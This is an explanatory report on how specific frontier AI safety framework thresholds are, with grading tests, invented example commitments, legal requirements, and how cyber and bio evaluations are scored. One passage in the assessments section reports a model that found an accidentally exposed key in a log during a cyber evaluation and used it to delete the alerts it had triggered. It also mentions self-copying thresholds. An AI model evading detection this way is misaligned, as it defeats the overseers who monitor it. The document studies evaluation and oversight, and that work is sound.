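# How Precise Should Thresholds Be in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks? Specificity as a Grading Criterion

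## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what are they asked to specify?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. The main risks are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out or assists large cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. The best-known examples, in their current versions, are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies take broadly similar approaches. Each describes in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and commits to test for them and to act if a model has them.

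People disagree about how precisely a company should have to define those things. A framework can discuss weapons, evaluations and safeguards at length and still leave a reader unable to tell what would make the company delay a release. Researchers who grade these documents often complain about this. Some companies respond that the science of measuring AI risk is too young for exact promises.

### From one company's policy to a legal requirement

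METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year, OpenAI followed by the end of the year, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024.

That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more have since joined. The central promise is to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). A threshold may refer to what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors".

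By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At that time, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter wording. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) responded to both by publishing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its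 approach.

### Threshold, assessment, response

A frontier safety framework is essentially a set of if-then promises, each with three parts. The threshold is the point at which the company must do more. The assessment is how the company finds out whether a model has reached that point. The response is what the company does then, such as tightening security, limiting what users can do with the model, or calling a halt.

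The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, built its guidance, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, around these parts. Thresholds, assessments and mitigations are three of the guidance's five components, and each corresponds to particular Seoul commitments. The other two are identifying the risks beforehand and governing the whole process. The Forum wants companies to give a rationale for their thresholds and say when and how often they will test, for instance after every two-, four- or sixfold increase in capability. It also wants them to describe the safeguards for each threshold in as much detail as they can without making the safeguards less effective.

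METR surveyed the twelve frameworks and found uneven coverage. All twelve contained some measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Nine set capability thresholds, while those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA described responses without defining the level of ability that would trigger them. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless. Eight stated conditions for halting development.

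OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows the three parts working together. Under the company's framework, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs them even during development. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had reached that view on 7 August and from then on required monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools. It also put Astra under its strictest security rules, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until they could meet those rules. OpenAI began these measures before further evaluations led it to confirm the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access,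 the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Four kinds of threshold

Everything else in a framework hangs on the threshold, and developers and regulators have tried several units for it.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply because developers can count training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and can even forecast it before the model exists. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which a general-purpose model may count as posing systemic risk. But the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), better algorithms let developers build a risky system with less compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss a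 harmful small model and make evaluators examine many harmless large ones. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and they are the most common kind in company frameworks. One of Anthropic's applies to AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A company can test for that ability, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the harm a model might do also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. They also observe that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to catastrophe and have neglected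 how likely that is, which can set the threshold lower than the risk justifies.

Risk thresholds state the limit directly, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how far a system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Written out, it looks like this:

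P(damage of X or more, with the system) − P(damage of X or more, without it) ≤ Y

The formula is attractive because it can apply to both cyberattacks and pathogens, so a company can see whether it is treating one danger more leniently than another. The company also has to decide how much risk it will accept before it knows a particular model's estimate. But nobody can look up either probability, because AI has no long accident record like aviation's and its failures may take new forms. A company that must stay under Y also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

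Meta introduced outcome thresholds in its February 2025 framework. The company lists outcomes it regards as intolerable, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The scenarios can stay the same as models change. "Uniquely" is hard to assess because the evaluator has to judge what the same attackers could have done without the model.

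Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk passes that limit. It would mostly rely on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, because it can test for an ability far more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a disaster. Frameworks don't always use the terms this way. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, had "risk thresholds" that were capability thresholds by this definition.

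### The same promise, written twice

An invented commitment shows what is at stake in the wording. Here is a vague version:

> If one of our models could give meaningful help to cybercriminals, as judged by rigorous evaluation, we will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing it.

And here is an exact one:

> A model crosses this threshold if it enables a person with a computing degree and no security training to take control of a small company's network within five days, when that person could not otherwise do so. Before every release, we will give this task to 60 such people, 30 with the model and 30 with only a search engine. We will treat the threshold as crossed if the success rate is at least 15 percentage points higher with the model. If it is crossed, we will withhold the model until outside testers succeed in fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts to misuse it.

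In the exact version, the gap between the two groups is what risk managers call a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable stand-in for the level of risk. The testers' success rate is a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. Under the combined rule, if the KRI reaches 15 points, the KCI must be below 1 percent.

The exact version lacks a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the developer says it will accept. Without one, a reader cannot tell why the developer chose 15 points over 5 or 50. Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerance" as a synonym for "risk threshold", but here the tolerance is the stated limit, and a risk threshold uses such a limit as a trigger.

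Any part of the promise can be vague even if the others are precise. If the company keeps the sentence about the computing graduate and the network but replaces the trial with "rigorous evaluation", readers know which ability worries the company but not what evidence would convince it that a model has that ability. If it keeps the trial and the 15 points but describes the danger only as "meaningful help to cybercriminals", anyone can check the result, but it is hard to argue about whether 15 points is the right cutoff when the company never explained what the cutoff is for. If the threshold and the trial are both exact but the company promises only "appropriate safeguards", everybody will know that the model has crossed the threshold, but the company can keep its word by doing almost anything.

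Real frameworks mix specific and open-ended language. Anthropic ties one of its thresholds for AI-driven research to a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and explains in a footnote what "double" means. In the same document, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft's thresholds for weapons mix the two within a single sentence. In the text that METR reproduces, a model is at the high level if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a STEM education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. Microsoft roughly describes the person and the weapon but does not define "meaningful". It defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is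 young.

Exact wording can also be badly chosen. Suppose there are 30 people in each group, and half of each group could do the task without the model. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more about one time in eight. A grader who rewarded the invented commitment for its numbers would have to judge separately whether those numbers are well chosen.

### Why outsiders grade the frameworks

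Companies write these frameworks themselves and mostly decide whether they have followed them. Grading is one of the few checks available to outsiders. It is partly meant to help people compare frameworks. METR keeps an index of them, *Published company policies*, hoping to encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

Companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would get 54 percent, three times the median score. It also found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or determine whether it had kept its promises. Some of this vagueness remains after a round of revisions. The Future of Life Institute's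 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, credits five developers with fuller frameworks but notes that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

A grade applies to one version of a framework, and frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The table lists the latest versions on record as of December 2026 for the three longest-running publishers, with the most recent month in which a source confirms each as current.

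| Developer | Framework | Date of version | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | May 2026 |

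OpenAI's main framework is the oldest of these and will probably be replaced first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, though the company still rated Astra under the existing text two weeks later.

The other nine publishers on METR's December 2025 list are Meta (Frontier AI Framework), Microsoft (Frontier Governance Framework), Amazon (Frontier Model Safety Framework), xAI (Risk Management Framework), NVIDIA (Frontier AI Risk Assessment), Magic (AGI Readiness Policy), Naver (AI Safety Framework), G42 (Frontier AI Safety Framework) and Cohere (Secure AI Frontier Model Framework). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited five developers, including Meta and xAI, with new or updated frameworks, so newer texts may have replaced the ones on METR's list.

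## What tests separate a specific threshold from a vague one?

A grader who calls a threshold vague should be able to show why. Five tests from government guidance and research since 2023 can help. First, different evaluators should reach the same verdict about a model. Second, readers should agree on what the text promises. Third, a third party should be able to carry out the framework. Fourth, outsiders should be able to predict the company's decisions and check them afterwards. Fifth, the threshold should include everything an evaluator needs to know. No single source lists all five, and the last two began as criticisms of existing frameworks.

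### Same verdict

The oldest test comes from the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a non-binding collection of safety practices compiled before that year's AI Safety Summit. It advises companies to tie each threshold to "specific, testable observations", so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has reached it. A company that does this can plan its response in advance and act immediately once a model reaches the threshold, and outsiders can check its decision.

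One test is whether two evaluators with the same test results would agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks would fail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as applying to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two evaluators could agree on every number in the results and still disagree about whether the uplift was "sufficient" or the scale "severe".

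Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but their evaluators have "the same resources" rather than the same information. They don't explain the change and may not have meant much by it, but it can make the test harder to pass. Evaluators with the same resources, such as the model, a budget and a pool of volunteers, may have to produce the results themselves instead of only interpreting a finished set, and one team may get more out of the model than another.

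Whether people can apply a threshold also depends on whether they have seen its details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold but kept a list of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would lead it to add protections. It shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators who have the list might well agree on whether a model has those capabilities, but members of the public can't check a model against a list they haven't seen.

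Exact numbers don't guarantee agreement either. A company might promise to keep the yearly chance that its model causes a billion dollars of damage below one in 10,000. The limit is clear, but evaluators would struggle to tell whether a model had exceeded it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected experts' views, reports that reliable methods for estimating such risks are lacking.

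The UK government doubted that any set of predefined observations could reliably catch every risk. It suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts, information from other developers and surprising results from exploratory testing. This extra evidence may well improve the assessment, but it gives evaluators more to disagree about.

### Same reading

People can disagree about what a company has promised before anyone has tested a model. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, worry that two people could interpret an imprecise framework's commitments differently, and they want graders to penalise this. They recommend avoiding jargon and ambiguous terms, keeping commitments short, and using the same term for the same thing throughout.

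Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues also reproduce, has two reasonable readings that commit Amazon to different things. It applies when a model gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". It is unclear whether those tools include other companies' AI models. If they do, Amazon's next model can give attackers more help without crossing the threshold whenever a competitor releases something stronger. If they don't, the model is compared with what attackers could do without AI.

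### Replication

Alaga and colleagues also ask for enough detail that a third party could implement the framework independently. They specifically mention pass and fail criteria for evaluations, so a framework that promises only "rigorous testing" would not meet this standard.

A framework can be specific about one risk and vague about another. *Scaling AI Safely* (Titus, Federation of American Scientists, 2024), an early review of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, makes this point. Anthropic's first policy clearly defined the tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, but it described the tests for misuse much less fully. Anthropic had warned that the misuse tests would be hard to design and would need several attempts.

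Developers have a good reason not to publish every detail of their tests, because people who want to misuse a model could study them. An auditor with confidential access could repeat the tests without making them public, and Alaga and colleagues suggest audits as one way to apply their rubric. A grader then has to decide whether a procedure that only a trusted auditor can repeat deserves the same credit as one that anyone can repeat.

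### Prediction and checking

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outsiders can hardly predict what companies will do, or tell whether they have kept their promises. This complaint suggests a two-part test for a threshold. Given a set of results, an outsider should be able to say what the company will do next, and to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

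xAI's promise about shutdowns fails on both counts. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it can do almost anything and still have kept that promise. Its commitment to share evaluation results was firmer. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that usually accompanies a new model, Stelling and colleagues could cite this as a failure to follow through.

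A company also fails if it keeps its results secret, however exact its threshold. But a company that promised to release every model regardless of results would pass easily. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their own scoring, where a company can get credit for a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Completeness

Jackson and colleagues compared developers' cyber thresholds and found that many depend on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them, or measure uplift without a clear baseline. The thresholds also often leave unclear whether evaluators should assess the model alone or as used by a particular attacker, although a novice and an expert might get very different results from it. A complete threshold would therefore specify the attacker, the tools, the baseline and the setting.

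Magic came fairly close to a specific threshold in 2024. A model meets one part of it if a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million worth of computing, would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure" with the model's help. An evaluator knows the attacker's skill, time and computing budget, but not what counts as a substantial chance or how well the attacker would do without the model.

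OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is specific about tools and the amount of human help, because it describes a "tool-augmented" model that works "without human intervention". But it also refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without defining how many systems or how well hardened they must be.

Even a clearly stated baseline can be a poor choice. Raman and colleagues say that comparing a new model with other AI models can help show how much risk one release adds. But if companies always do this, each increase may look small while the total risk keeps growing. They object most strongly to this comparison when anyone can download the model, because its developer can't withdraw it later. A grader might reasonably credit a company for stating its baseline and still criticise the baseline it chose.

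### Titus's clarity criterion

The third of Titus's nine criteria for a robust framework is that companies should clearly define capability levels and risk thresholds, with the thresholds "quantified robustly enough to hold developers accountable to their commitments". OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Anthropic's to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Titus judged both under-specified because reasonable people would disagree about what they meant. Safeguards also cost money, so a company has an incentive to interpret an ambiguous threshold in its own favour.

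Putting a number on a threshold is a good rule of thumb, but some thresholds are testable without one. For example, observers would rarely disagree about whether a model had copied itself to a second computer without human help. They might disagree about whether one success in a thousand attempts counts, in which case the threshold does need a number. Stelling and colleagues look for measurable conditions, which can be quantitative or qualitative.

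In a Federation of American Scientists paper, Titus asks companies to quantify thresholds only "to the extent possible", because little is known about how to measure these risks. Requiring more precision than that might lead companies to satisfy criteria that soon go out of date instead of judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Repairing a vague threshold

Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, makes a convenient example because a company can count the victims in a trial. Here is an invented threshold:

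> If a model significantly increases the threat from phishing, we will strengthen its safeguards before release.

It fails all five tests.

| Test | Problem with the wording | What the company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Evaluators can disagree about what is "significant" | A cutoff |
| Same reading | The "threat" could mean more emails, more convincing emails or larger losses | One outcome to measure |
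| Replication | There is no procedure to repeat | A trial with sample sizes and time limits |
| Prediction and checking | Almost any change would "strengthen" the safeguards, and the results can stay secret | A definite response and a date for publishing results |
| Completeness | The attacker, tools, baseline and setting are missing | All four |

With those additions, it might read:

> A model crosses this threshold if people with no experience of fraud can use it to obtain at least twice as many passwords by email as similar people who have a search engine but no AI. Before every release, we will recruit 40 such people and give the model to 20 of them, chosen at random. Each person will have one day to write 25 emails, using the recipients' public profiles. We will send the emails to 1,000 office workers whose employers have agreed to the trial, with ordinary spam filters switched on. If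 the model crosses the threshold, we will withhold it until the result of a repeat trial with new safeguards falls below the threshold. Within 30 days, we will publish the number of passwords each group obtained.

This is much better, but evaluators could still disagree. Suppose the group with the model obtains 36 passwords and the other group obtains 20. The ratio is 1.8, below the limit of 2. But the samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result) runs from about 1.1 to 3.1, even if every email counts as an independent attempt.

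Raman and colleagues mention that a developer can handle such uncertainty by comparing the threshold with either the average uplift or the upper end of the interval. This model is below the threshold by the average but above it by the upper end. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore reach opposite verdicts, so the company has to state which figure counts. Raman and colleagues would treat an interval that overlaps the threshold as a reason to run a larger trial. At these success rates, the company would need about 12,800 recipients in each group, instead of 500, to bring the upper end below 2.

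If the company keeps the small trial and chooses the upper end, the more cautious option, everyone with the same data will reach the same verdict, and a competent team could run the trial from the text. But a second team might still get a different result. If both groups obtain 20 passwords, the upper end is about 1.8 and the model is under the threshold. If the group with the model happens to obtain 23 instead, the upper end is about 2.1 and the model is over it, so chance differences in how three office workers behave can change the verdict. The threshold therefore passes the replication test and the UK government's version of the same-verdict test, but it can fail the Berkeley version, which requires teams with the same resources to agree.

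The extra sentence also makes the threshold harder to read, since many readers don't know what a confidence interval is. Alaga and colleagues want commitments to be short and free of technical terms, yet complete enough for someone else to implement. The company could put a plain statement in the main text and the full procedure in an appendix, as long as it says which one applies if they conflict.

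Jackson and colleagues would probably object to the cutoff itself, since they consider strict yes-or-no limits a weakness. A model that scores just under 2 is hardly safer than one that scores just over it. They recommend Bayesian networks, which combine different kinds of evidence by linking uncertain quantities through probabilities. For phishing, a network might use the persuasiveness of the emails, the number that criminals send and the strength of spam filters to estimate the chance of serious losses.

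Such an estimate could be more informative about the actual risk than one trial. But where data are scarce, the network has to rely on expert opinion, and teams that consult different experts may get different answers. The company would still have to decide what probability is too high. A simple cutoff is cruder, but an outsider can check it much more easily.

### What the law requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to passing these tests than California's law does. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must then base their decision on whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the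 model on the result.

Under Measure 4.1, the criteria are risk tiers that "are measurable" and that companies define in terms of model capabilities. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to choose in advance, so they can't simply loosen the limit when a release is due. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also points out that companies have to decide beforehand which levels of capability would be unacceptable.

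The original phishing promise would have trouble meeting this standard because nobody can measure "significantly" without a further definition. The repaired version has a quantity to measure. But a measurable threshold can still be incomplete. A company can measure a benchmark score without saying which attacker it has in mind or what that attacker could do without the model.

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Jackson and colleagues write that the law obliges developers to specify measurable thresholds, but this provision only requires them to describe their approach, which could be vague.

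The law is more exact about the harm it covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But even this definition relies on "material", a word that Jackson and colleagues criticise in company frameworks.

The flexibility seems deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as taking a lighter touch than an earlier California bill, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers also simplified the disclosure requirements while revising the bill.

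Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, and people have already disputed whether OpenAI complied. An exact threshold therefore gives the state a clearer promise to enforce than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may increase a company's legal exposure, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

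## Can an assessment show that a biological or cyber threshold has been crossed?

Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, because that would mean letting volunteers try to make a weapon. Evaluators instead test a safer task and infer from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. This evidence is often good enough to show that a weak model is below a threshold, but it is much harder to show that a strong model is above one. In several important cases, companies have added safeguards without deciding whether their model had crossed the threshold.

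### From a feared harm to a decision

To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company usually starts with a harm scenario, which describes how a particular kind of attacker could cause severe damage. The company works out which abilities a model would need to make that possible, chooses tasks that stand in for those abilities, and scores the model on them. It also has to decide what score counts as a pass and how much safety margin to leave in case the model is more dangerous than its score indicates.

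OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced security flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. This is a reasonable starting point, but OpenAI is assuming that future attackers will need the same skills. Someone running thousands of copies of a fairly unreliable model might still do serious damage.

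OpenAI then chose a test for each skill. In "capture the flag" puzzles, the model breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In CVE-Bench, it looks for real flaws in web applications. In Cyber Range, it attacks a simulated computer network. None of these tests quite matches the High threshold, which a model reaches if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Cyber Range doesn't yet include defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

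Scores depend on how many successful attempts evaluators require. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios. Under this rule, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario about 81 percent of the time. If evaluators required success in half of the attempts, the same model would almost never pass. Requiring one success is appropriate for assessing the threat from an attacker who can keep trying, but not from one who gets caught after the first failure.

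Evaluators also have to decide how to score unintended solutions and refusals. In one cyber scenario, the model set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model failed, and its final score is a failure, although the first run was arguably better evidence of hacking ability. In biology, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave only a deliberately limited answer to 30 percent of the questions on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, which lowered its score. For threshold decisions, OpenAI counts such responses as successes to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge.

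Pass marks involve even more judgement. For biology, OpenAI compares models with human experts, and the result depends on the test. Every model in its comparison beat the median expert's 22.1 percent on a set of 350 virology questions, but none reached the median expert's 42 percent on questions about correcting published laboratory protocols. On another troubleshooting test, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. That is roughly the third-best score, so a slightly different group could easily have produced a different mark. It is also unclear how relevant these comparisons are to the biological threshold, which is about how much a model helps novices.

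Near a pass mark, a small difference in score can change the result. OpenAI had judged the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be rated High. That model scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. The test had 34 problems with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three successful attempts out of 102. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, those three attempts decided the result on that test. The gap was much larger on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80 percent.

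Two testers may rank the same models in different orders. Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported that it solved 86 percent of a set of network-attack challenges, while the older GPT-5.2-thinking solved 100 percent. On the 11 Cyber Range scenarios that OpenAI gave to both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and GPT-5.2-thinking passed 7. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

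OpenAI calls good results on its three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A model that fails one of them is probably below the threshold, but even excellent results on all three can't show on their own that a model has crossed it.

The safety margin is the least certain part of an assessment. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It then removed the number from the policy. It still considered a precise buffer a worthwhile goal, but thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

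### The words that decide the verdict

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its members' biological thresholds were variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Like many cyber thresholds, these thresholds describe the amount of help only with an undefined word such as "significant".

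The table shows the words that matter most in four companies' thresholds. Google DeepMind and Meta have since updated the frameworks quoted here.

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds use known weapons; "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing new ones | None in its main policy |
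| OpenAI (April 2025) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" | "sufficient uplift" for severe additional harm |
| Meta (February 2025) | "uniquely enable" low- or moderately skilled groups to succeed at complex biological work | "uniquely enable" outcomes such as an automated attack on a well-protected company |

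OpenAI's biological threshold precisely defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline for comparison as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Only the word "meaningful" is open to interpretation.

Anthropic's wording for known weapons has become less specific. In May 2025, Anthropic compared an attacker with full access to the model to one with the online resources of 2023, and assumed both had funding and up to a year. The July 2026 threshold still specifies the attacker's technical background but gives no baseline or time limit.

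For new weapons, Anthropic goes into much more detail. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team can use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to Covid-19. This is clearer than "significant uplift" because it depends on whether the team could manage without the specialist. But this more specific threshold is also harder to test, because nobody can run a realistic trial in which the team designs a new weapon.

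A threshold's wording can also affect whether a model is judged to have crossed it. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold for advanced weapons work applied to a model that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to the 2025 threshold, but Anthropic had revised the threshold again in May 2026 and judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new one.

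Meta's cyber scenarios include a more concrete comparison. In the version that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, the model must automate an attack for "significantly less than cost of services on black market", in a short time, or both. An evaluator could at least look for a price, although black-market prices are hard to observe and "significantly less" still needs a number. The word "uniquely" may matter more, because a model that only matches a tool attackers already have would not be unique.

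Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold for a grader to assess, although the company tests for cyber abilities and restricts access to them. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic defines tiers of cyber risk in a separate document for regulators. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports stronger overall cyber abilities than in any model Anthropic had released before. In response, Anthropic set the filters on Fable, the generally available version, to block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. This is also a safety margin, but it applies to the safeguards rather than to the threshold that triggers them.

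### Compared with what?

Uplift is always relative to a baseline. Suppose a company uses a harmless laboratory exercise to stand in for weapons work. It considers the threshold crossed if the model raises the success rate by at least 15 percentage points. Here are some invented results:

| Comparison | Baseline | With the new model | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who otherwise have only a search engine | 10% | 32% | +22 points | Crossed |
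| Novices who otherwise have an existing AI model | 28% | 32% | +4 points | Not crossed |
| Experts who otherwise have only a search engine | 60% | 66% | +6 points | Not crossed |
| Novices with the model, against experts without AI | 60% | 32% | −28 points | Not crossed |

The model is the same in every row, but a company that compares novices with and without AI would have to act, while one that compares its model with a competitor's would not. The last row resembles the expert comparisons in OpenAI's biology tests. By that comparison, the model doesn't look very dangerous, even though it more than triples a novice's chance of success.

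Raman and colleagues also warn about always comparing a new model with existing AI. In this example, five models in a row could each add 4 points without crossing the 15-point line, even though together they add 20.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, avoids this but makes less sense as it ages. Suppose 26 percent of novices succeed with a weaker model, 16 points more than with the search engine alone, so the model crosses the threshold. But novices can already get a 28 percent success rate from an existing model, so withholding this one would protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixed standards could hold a company back while competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline is also hard to recreate in a trial, because many ordinary search engines now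 include AI answers.

Reporting both comparisons makes sense because the fixed one measures how far abilities have risen overall, while the comparison with current tools measures what one release contributes. The developer would still have to state in its framework which comparison triggers action.

Even a gain of 6 points could matter for experts, because they may be able to attempt much more dangerous things than novices. A single 15-point cutoff for both groups would therefore be hard to justify, although it would be simple to apply. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people, but several companies also have thresholds for experts.

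### Could an uplift trial settle it?

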